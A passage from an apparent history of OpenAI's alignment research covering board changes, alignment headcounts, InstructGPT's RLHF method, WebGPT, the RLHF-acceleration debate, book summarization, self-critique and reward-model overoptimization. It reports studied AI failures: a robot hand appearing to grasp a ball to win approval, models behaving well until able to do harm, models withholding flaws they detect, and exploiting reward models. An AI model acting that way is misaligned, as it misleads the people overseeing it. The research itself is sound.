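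Hilton offered this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and added that they had encouraged employees to learn about alignment at several recent all-staff meetings. One critic replied that an acquaintance had needed to explain inner alignment to a very senior person at OpenAI. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model adopts the goal its trainers rewarded, and by 2022 alignment researchers had been arguing about it for years. Another commenter thought he knew who was meant, and said this person now accepted the problem and was worried about it, or at least said he was. Neither named the person. If the story is true, at least one of OpenAI's leaders came to these arguments late but took them seriously.

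Sutskever's half-time work on safety arguably mattered more than a vice president's full-time work would have, because he was a founder, set the research agenda, and sat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. But he didn't shift his time until about a year and a half after the safety leaders left, and Hilton didn't describe what he did with that time. He presumably still spent the other half making models more capable. In July 2023, he and Leike began co-leading the new Superalignment team.

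### Karnofsky's seat on the board

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, gave OpenAI $30 million. After the departures, he was still on the board and was married to a founder of Anthropic.

Karnofsky still stayed on the board for most of 2021. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, John Loeber pieced together the sequence from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing the conflict of interest, and OpenAI made no announcement. Helen Toner's name replaced his on the website's list of directors between October and November. The 2021 tax filing lists both, but it covers anyone who served during the year, so they may never have sat on the board together.

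OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. In a recent paper, she had called for new ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about AI accidents. Altman said her emphasis on safety was critical to the company's mission. Four months before she was appointed, OpenAI had given a board seat to Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, for his knowledge of public policy (OpenAI, 2021).

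Loeber infers from the Open Philanthropy connection that Karnofsky picked Toner to take his seat. A commenter on Loeber's essay objected that the arrangement behind the seat had covered only three years and had expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but couldn't have forced the board to accept her. The commenter's account is more plausible if he or she is right about the terms, though Karnofsky's recommendation could still have counted for a lot.

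OpenAI replaced Karnofsky on its board with another safety-minded director from the same circle, but that did not make up for losing Daniela Amodei. An outside director can question the chief executive and vote to remove him, but she has a job elsewhere and doesn't attend the meetings where staff decide which customers get access to a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for more capable models.

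### From seven alignment researchers to thirty

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton estimated that in August 2022 the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He added that researchers were around half the organisation, which implies a total of roughly 290 people. Alignment researchers were therefore about a fifth of the researchers and a tenth of all staff.

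The more than fourfold increase from seven people at the end of 2020 to thirty less than two years later probably overstates the growth, because the two figures count different groups. The first covers only the Reflection team, while the second covers everyone on the research staff who worked on a list of projects. These included InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. On the broader definition, the 2020 figure would probably have been higher than seven, with people such as Tom Henighan included. Counting interpretability researchers would raise the 2020 figure further but add little to the later one, since most of that work had stopped by 2022.

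The size of that adjustment matters because the whole company had grown too. The table uses an assumed headcount of 115 at the end of 2020, consistent with the usual figure of "somewhat more than a hundred". The first row starts from Hilton's figure of seven, and the other two use larger starting figures for comparison.

| Alignment researchers at the end of 2020 | Growth to 30 by August 2022 | Share of staff in 2020 | Share of staff in August 2022 |
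|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.3 times | 6% | 10% |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 10% | 10% |
| 15 | 2 times | 13% | 10% |

If about twelve people were doing alignment research, by Hilton's later definition, when Anthropic's founders left, then the number doing it grew only as fast as OpenAI itself. The true figure was probably below twelve without Olah's interpretability team, since Hilton called the Reflection team the main group, but it could easily have been higher with that team included. Alignment's share of OpenAI's staff may therefore have risen or fallen, even though the number of people doing it certainly rose.

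The comparison understates what OpenAI did in two ways. Hilton explained in the comments that he had counted only research staff, so the thirty didn't include applied staff, who worked on the commercial side, such as an engineer building safeguards into a product. The net increase is also smaller than the number of new people the work needed. At most four of the thirty had been on the Reflection team in 2020, so at least 26 had come from outside or from other teams at OpenAI.

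A commenter gave a much lower estimate, the equivalent of about ten full-time safety researchers at OpenAI, perhaps slightly fewer, and said he might be wrong. He counted someone whose work was half capabilities and half alignment as half a person. He also considered InstructGPT and WebGPT almost entirely capabilities work, because they made OpenAI's models more useful to customers. Another commenter objected that the first was guessing at people's motives, and said that several InstructGPT authors plainly cared about safety, including, he believed, the first two.

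The count of ten is a reason for caution about the thirty, but comparing it with the seven doesn't show that alignment barely grew, because a strict enough judge would discount some of the seven too. The Reflection team's summarization project, for example, was also RLHF on a GPT model. The dispute is mostly about whether making today's models do what users want counts as preparation for more dangerous ones. Hilton thought it did, and he worked on such projects himself.

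In May 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Hilton said he was no longer confident in his earlier opinions that its leaders cared about existential risk and that their disagreements with critics were largely about facts. He let his factual claims about 2022 stand, including the headcounts.

### Where the recruits came from

The community that supplied OpenAI's first safety researchers also supplied their successors, according to Karen Hao in *Gods and Demons*. She writes that the growing AI safety movement "restocked OpenAI's Safety clan", her name for the people inside the company who worried most about catastrophe, while it also filled Anthropic's ranks.

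Effective altruists' funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Most of the increase came from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started the Future Fund at the beginning of 2022, and it closed when his company collapsed that November. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had also persuaded many people that the danger from AI was closer than they had thought. On effective altruist and AI safety forums, members encouraged one another to take jobs at the big laboratories, especially those they thought needed watching, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

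In his post on one of those forums, for example, Hilton called OpenAI a great place to work for anyone who wanted to reduce existential risk. He expected its leaders to welcome talented researchers who wanted to start new alignment projects. By 2024 he thought he might have overstated how good it was.

Hao doesn't say how many of the new staff came this way. Hilton, who had no survey to go on, thought that only a minority of all employees would have named existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining, and that the proportion was higher among those in safety roles. Some people became concerned only after they arrived, and others may have moved into alignment from elsewhere in the company, so the community can't account for all of the growth.

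The recruits arrived with the same fears that had set Dario Amodei against Altman. According to Hao, more and more people in that camp came to see Altman in the worst light after the Anthropic founders left. OpenAI had replaced many of the people it lost with others who were likely to raise the same objections. They could also now leave for Anthropic, a competitor run by former OpenAI employees that was hiring from the same pool.

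### Should safety have had its own executive?

Murati made OpenAI's case for integration in the December 2020 statement. She said the company was only starting to understand how models like GPT-3 behaved and would gain experience with safe deployment by using them carefully in products. She also promised that research on AI's effects would continue independently of immediate product goals.

There was a good case for this. Customers use a model in ways that no researcher thinks to test, and a safety team separate from the product may learn of a problem only after the launch date is fixed. An executive responsible for both the launch and its safety can't dismiss the problem as another department's. OpenAI's safety researchers had never been very separate, since they had built GPT-3.

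But Murati also had to weigh safety against her own product deadlines. When research and safety each had a vice president, a serious disagreement between safety and the rest of the company could go to Altman, who had to overrule someone. Under the new arrangement, Murati could settle such a disagreement herself, and Altman might never hear of it. One commenter on Hilton's post compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to cut carbon emissions, and doubted that a company pushing in two directions would push equally hard in both.

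The old arrangement may not have worked well. Daniela Amodei was in charge of safety and policy when OpenAI opened the API in June 2020. She may have changed the terms of the launch, but there is no public record of what she blocked or delayed. If her brother's complaint about the incomplete customer list is accurate, even a vice president couldn't count on knowing who was using the model. An executive with sole responsibility for safety can do little to make a release safer without full information and some power to stop it.

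How much the loss mattered depends largely on which dangers one has in mind. Another of Hilton's commenters distinguished high-stakes problems that appear in experiments before it is too late from those that don't. False answers and abuse by customers appear quickly once people use a product, and Murati's approach was probably better than a separate department for dealing with them. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm would give its makers no early warning, and its good record with customers would be an argument for releasing it. Someone without a product to launch can more easily resist that argument. Hilton answered that OpenAI's leaders knew most of these arguments and had reached different conclusions.

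By mid-2023 OpenAI had partly separated the two again. Leike told Wiblin that fixing and monitoring current systems would continue within the ChatGPT product, while the Superalignment team would work on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

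## What did the new alignment team do with the project it inherited?

In 2020 Christiano had hoped that one small team could both fix the models OpenAI was selling and prepare for ones that might be dangerous. A few months before he left, he advertised for engineers and researchers to join the Reflection team and help align GPT-3. He thought GPT-3 was similar enough to the AI systems people worried about that the team could work on the main problems directly, and he told applicants that the work was not just practice. He also argued that it made commercial sense, because customers were already using GPT-3 through the API, and a model that tried to help them would be a much better product than one that guessed the next word of a web page.

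The team was then spending about 20 percent of its effort applying basic alignment methods to the API. It spent about 60 percent on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising texts longer than the trainers had time to read. The remaining 20 percent went to conceptual research on tasks that nobody knew how to oversee and to experiments in which people debated each other. Christiano expected ideas to move from the conceptual work to prototypes and eventually to products.

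Christiano remarked in 2021 that his old team still existed, and under Leike it continued most of its earlier projects. InstructGPT came out of the API work, and the work on long texts led to a model that summarised whole books. The conceptual research is harder to trace, since Christiano had left to concentrate on theory.

The two projects also shared people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) presented InstructGPT as a joint project of the Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as team leads. Ouyang, Wu and Lowe had all worked on the Reflection team's summarization paper, and all three were primary authors of the InstructGPT paper. Christiano was also a primary author, though he had left OpenAI over a year before the paper came out in March 2022. Amanda Askell, another author, had moved to Anthropic.

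The project was older than the Reflection team. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he meant to try RLHF on language models as early as 2017, but that a prototype he built with Radford didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018 and finished a first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. After the summarization paper, some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and they eventually became a separate team led by Lowe. This account differs slightly from the InstructGPT paper, which refers to a single Alignment team. But Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the company's practical and scalable alignment teams worked closely together, so the boundary may not have mattered much.

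### How the team trained InstructGPT

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained the problem using the example of a request to describe the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 could bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as a random web page might. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures so that everyone could see them.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who were good at spotting sensitive text and whose rankings of outputs mostly matched the researchers' own. The training then had three steps.

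The team began by training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write most of the prompts (11,295 of the 12,725 used in training), because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3.

Next came the reward model. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team took a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, replaced its last layer so that it gave a single score instead of text, and trained it on these pairs to minimise the following loss:

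$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the output the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other output, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. $K$ is the number of outputs in the ranking, so the fraction in front averages over all pairs of those outputs.

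Suppose the reward model gives the simple Moon answer 1.5 and the lecture on relativity 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a contractor will prefer the simple answer 73 percent of the time. If the contractor does, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the contractor prefers the lecture, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and it pushes the gap about 2.7 times as hard after the wrong prediction as after the right one. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 points to every score would not change it.

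Contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. The team trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors, then used them to predict the choices of the rest. The predictions were correct 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the contractors whose choices were used in training. The models had therefore learned preferences that the contractors shared, not just one person's habits.

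In the last step, the model from the imitation step wrote answers to some 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model to raise the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

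The symbol $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives a piece of text, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives it. The logarithm grows as these probabilities diverge, and $\beta$, which the team set to 0.02, determines the size of the resulting penalty. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the new model makes each token 1.65 times as likely as the old one did. The logarithm is about 0.5 per token, or 50 in total, so the penalty is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ point. That would cancel the simple Moon answer's whole advantage over the lecture.

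The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people ranked. Without the penalty, PPO can train the model to give answers that score very well but read badly. The final term rewards the model for still predicting GPT-3's original training text, and the team added it to fix a side effect that appeared in testing.

Very little of this was new. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the Reflection team had already used imitation, a reward model and PPO, in that order, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The InstructGPT team extended the method to almost anything customers might ask for, and added the full rankings and the original training text. This supports the view that the Reflection team had left its successor a working method. It also explains how a team that had just lost its leader could produce OpenAI's best-known alignment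 result within about a year.

### Better answers, but not safer ones in every way

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

To test whether GPT-3 only needed a better prompt, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request that would get GPT-3 to follow it. They used Almeida's version, which scored higher with the reward model, and InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 71 percent of the time. InstructGPT also did well with contractors who had supplied none of its training data, and on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ordinary users might have judged differently, since the contractors were following OpenAI's instructions.

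The results for truthfulness are harder to interpret. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the facts in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The team also used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they called the human-rated improvement "small but significant". They thanked two of the benchmark's creators for warning them that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains. The TruthfulQA row below uses that scoring, so its figures probably overstate the improvement.

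| Automatic test, 175-billion-parameter models | GPT-3 | After imitation only | After reinforcement learning | InstructGPT (with original training text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity score, no special instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
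| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), with examples | 79% | 74% | 76% | 82% |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic, because it was better at following instructions. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

The instructions to the contractors partly explain this. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed the order for the final evaluation. The team knew about the mismatch and said that teaching a model when to refuse would involve difficult decisions that it was leaving for later. Ouyang and colleagues thought their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually did what the user asked, even if it could cause harm.

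Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from the human feedback used to train it. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories. The team had told contractors to reward humility, but the reward model could learn to separate modest answers from evasive ones only if the contractors' ratings did. The team suspected that it had learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

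Reinforcement learning alone also made the model worse than GPT-3 at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translating French. The researchers called this loss of ability from alignment an "alignment tax". Making the penalty for drifting a hundred times stronger than usual did not solve the problem. Adding the original training text worked better and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT was still behind on translation and two reading tests. The tax matters because a developer under competitive pressure may skip a safety method that makes its model less capable.

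The method required little additional compute. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks customers wanted done, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This was good news both for people who wanted companies to spend money on alignment and for anyone who wanted to sell a language model.

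Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that InstructGPT had human values. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The prompts came from customers whom OpenAI had mostly admitted from a waiting list. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which biased the group of customers towards their networks.

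### From a beta test to ChatGPT

In early 2021, just as Christiano was leaving, OpenAI began testing the first InstructGPT model with customers. That version had learned only by imitating examples, and its users' prompts then supplied most of the material for the later training steps.

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Not all of the API's models used reinforcement learning after that. Text-davinci-002, a popular model from 2022, was trained with supervised learning on examples that people rated highly, while its successor, text-davinci-003, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

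OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It trained ChatGPT in the same three steps as InstructGPT, but collected conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman had built it. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, had also worked on InstructGPT. Leike's biography on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, lists both InstructGPT and ChatGPT among the projects he was involved in. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

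Within two years, the smallest part of Christiano's plan that anyone had expected to sell had become the basis of the fastest-growing consumer application analysts could recall.

### WebGPT

While some of the team worked on getting models to follow instructions, others used the same method to make answers easier to check. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could type commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll or quote passages, and it then wrote an answer with the quoted passages as references. These references let the people judging the answers check claims against their sources without researching the whole subject themselves.

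This project also drew on suggestions from people who had left OpenAI. Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested it, and Dario Amodei had suggested working on factual errors in language models.

The team collected about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Almost all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. After training the model to imitate the examples, the team had it write 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

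People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues trusted the comparison with demonstrators more, because Reddit users often put little effort into their answers and rarely cite sources. A model that only copied its demonstrators would probably not beat them, so the 56 percent result suggests that it gained something more from people's comparisons of answers.

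On TruthfulQA, 75 percent of WebGPT's answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. References help only if they are fair, because a model can quote a real page accurately and still mislead by leaving out contrary evidence from other pages. A judge who sees only the model's quotations would have trouble noticing the omission.

### Did this work make AI safer or bring it sooner?

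Critics who described InstructGPT and WebGPT as capabilities work worried that useful models would earn money to pay for larger ones, and that dangerous models might then arrive before anyone knew how to control them. Some added that capabilities researchers would have had to work out RLHF anyway to sell their models, so people who cared about safety would have done better to study the failures that RLHF doesn't fix, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want.

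Christiano published his reply on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He argued that the simplest plausible plans for alignment all have people judge what a model does and then train it on those judgments. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell good work from bad, and because a model might behave well until it can cause irreversible harm. But the methods meant to address those failures, including debate between models and recursive reward modelling, also train on expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical and had little interest in what might go wrong with it, so someone had to build the simple version first to get them interested.

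He thought the commercial effect was small. In his view, imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to their profits. He compared making AI less useful on purpose to keeping taxes painful so voters will oppose new ones. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

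He did not accept that RLHF hides problems, since researchers can still train models without it and study what happens. He also pointed out that RLHF makes some realistic failures easier to produce in a laboratory, such as a model learning to fool a weak judge. He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if training on human judgments could never work for powerful AI, but he didn't find the arguments for that view convincing.

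Habryka replied that he found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. The only other capabilities lab he knew of that had set up RLHF was Anthropic, which had many former OpenAI employees. He also complained that people working on RLHF had told him both that it would not speed up AI much and that nobody else was likely to do it.

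Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, released when the public had not noticed how good the models had become. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model since GPT-3. He expected that a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that Schulman would have built something like ChatGPT regardless. Habryka didn't think Schulman's example proved the point, since Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it sped up AI.

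Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the largest imitation-trained model 73 percent of the time, but the imitation in that test was fairly crude. Christiano was thinking of the later text-davinci-002, and had seen comparisons in which RLHF gave text-davinci-003 only a modest advantage over it. Both could be right if RLHF was a big improvement in 2021 and better imitation had closed much of the gap by 2022.

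Habryka found another test in February 2023, when Microsoft released Sydney, a Bing chatbot that became hostile towards some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour to show that a commercial chatbot needed the method. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, and that users could manipulate it through the web pages it searched. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so its behaviour is weak evidence about whether commercial chatbots need RLHF.

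Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. These are rough guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and they cover the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, only part of which is due to RLHF.

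Habryka seems right that the work was commercially important, and this was probably no accident, since Christiano's own advertisement had promised that it would be. It is much less clear that the work would have come much later without OpenAI's safety researchers. Anthropic and DeepMind are poor evidence that others would have done it independently, because former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic and Irving had moved to DeepMind. But once language models were good enough to sell, every developer had a reason to make them follow instructions and could learn how from the published papers.

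Christiano made a more damaging admission, that he had misjudged the benefits of developing RLHF early. He had wanted it early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as debate and splitting a task into parts. He had expected those methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later judged that he had underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost less than he had thought. He also thought that safety researchers' role in training large language models was a better argument against their record than anything to do with RLHF. That criticism applies to Dario Amodei's group at least as much as to the team that stayed.

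In post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers have since replaced many human comparisons with feedback from other AI models. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer.

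## How did the team plan to align systems that people cannot check?

A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but people still have to judge whether a summary of a novel is fair, or whether a million lines of code do what the customer wanted. RLHF fails when those judgments are wrong. In the RLHF experiments of 2017, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Another camera angle would have revealed this, but there is no equivalent check for a long piece of technical work.

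When Christiano left, researchers had three main proposals for helping people judge AI systems' answers, all from 2018. Christiano's iterated amplification and Leike's recursive reward modelling both used models to help a person with parts of a hard question. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. All three depend on people being able to reach a hard judgment through easier ones. Researchers had tried them mostly on toy problems, or with people playing the models' part.

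### Summarising books the raters hadn't read

The team's first large test was summarizing novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Rating a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel first, which would have made each rating over 50 times as expensive as with the paper's method. Christiano and Leike both managed the project, which spanned the change of leadership. The other five authors had all worked on the Reflection team's summarization paper. The authors thanked Amodei, Irving and Barnes for their thinking about the research agenda.

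A simple program cuts the book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarises each one. The program joins the summaries, the model summarises those, and so on until one summary is left. Each round makes the text five to ten times shorter. If each round makes it eight times shorter, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then about 1,560, then about 195. The model also sees its earlier summaries from the same round, so it has some idea of the story so far.

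The team used its existing methods to train the model. Contractors judged each summary only against the text it condensed, either one passage or a batch of shorter summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Anyone who doubts a claim in the final summary can also trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

Training began with the opening passages of each book, because the model couldn't practise summarising summaries until it wrote decent ones. The team then added one second-round summary of the first 10 to 13 passages. A model whose training stopped there did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. Encouragingly, this suggests that people may not have to supervise every level. But training on the higher levels should also have helped, and the last and largest model trained that way was worse than the one before it.

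For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two contractors read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5 percent of the best models' summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 percent scored 5 out of 7. On average, the models' summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

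RLHF clearly beat imitation in the largest models, which is the most useful result for oversight. The raters in training had seen only fragments of the book, yet training on their choices produced summaries that people who had read the whole book rated higher.

Some errors showed the method's limits. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater in the next round sees the proposal in the summary and has no reason to question it. Similarly, a detail that matters in the last chapter of a detective story may look trivial in the third, and a good summary of the third chapter would leave it out. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that splitting up a task assumes people or models can do the parts separately, and that nobody knows how many real tasks are like that.

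### Models that point out flaws

A model can also help raters by pointing out what is wrong with an answer, without anyone splitting up the task. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to do this by imitating critiques that contractors had written. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

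Contractors then listed the flaws in a summary, either without help or with up to eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some that were deliberately misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot.

| Result | Without help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which contractors found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
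| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their writers called valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws are the best evidence, because the person who wrote the summary knew what was wrong with it. On the other measures, contractors might have agreed with whatever the model suggested. The last row makes that less likely, since the share of valid critiques hardly fell. Even so, contractors with the model's help missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them ten minutes at most. People wrote the misleading summaries, so the experiment can't show how well critiques would work against a model trained to fool its raters.

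Larger models wrote answers that were harder to fault, but they were also better at finding the flaws in their own answers. This matters because the approach fails if models become convincing faster than they become good critics. Saunders and colleagues didn't think the trend had to hold, and they didn't know whether it would continue if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

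The researchers also checked whether the critiques mentioned everything the model could detect. For each question, the model wrote two answers. The researchers chose between them once using the model's estimate of whether each answer had flaws, and once using its written critiques, which people had checked. For the summaries, using the estimate led to better choices than using the critiques, and the difference didn't shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected some flaws that they didn't put into words. Some of the difference may be harmless, since the estimate could reflect clues such as a particular contractor's style. In two of the four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, using the critiques led to better choices.

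If the difference is real, it is a serious problem for this kind of help, because a rater can't check a flaw that the model never mentions. Christiano's new organisation was working on the same problem, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". It wanted to get models to report what they have worked out, even when people can't tell whether the reports are true.

### How far can training push a reward model?

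Even with better ratings, training could still exploit a reward model's errors, which is the problem InstructGPT's penalty for drifting was meant to limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly this happens.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's choices. As they optimised answers to score higher on one of the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

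They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the top-scoring of $n$ answers, as the WebGPT team had done with 64. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio that InstructGPT's penalty uses, and took its square root, $d$. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

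$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much each step away from the original model helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that benefit. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas.

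Suppose that for best-of-$n$, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 (invented numbers). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where it is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and distance is its square root, so a distance of 2 means choosing from about 150 answers. At a distance of 3, which takes about 22,000 answers, the gain is only 0.75. The answer chosen from the larger set gets a higher score from the small reward model but a lower one from the gold model.

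Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which means they remained more reliable as answers were optimized against them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

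In these experiments, the kind of penalty InstructGPT used worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might change this result. Collecting new comparisons during training looked more promising. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round, splitting the training into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score.

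Later work supports the shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that have no separate reward model, but that a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons.

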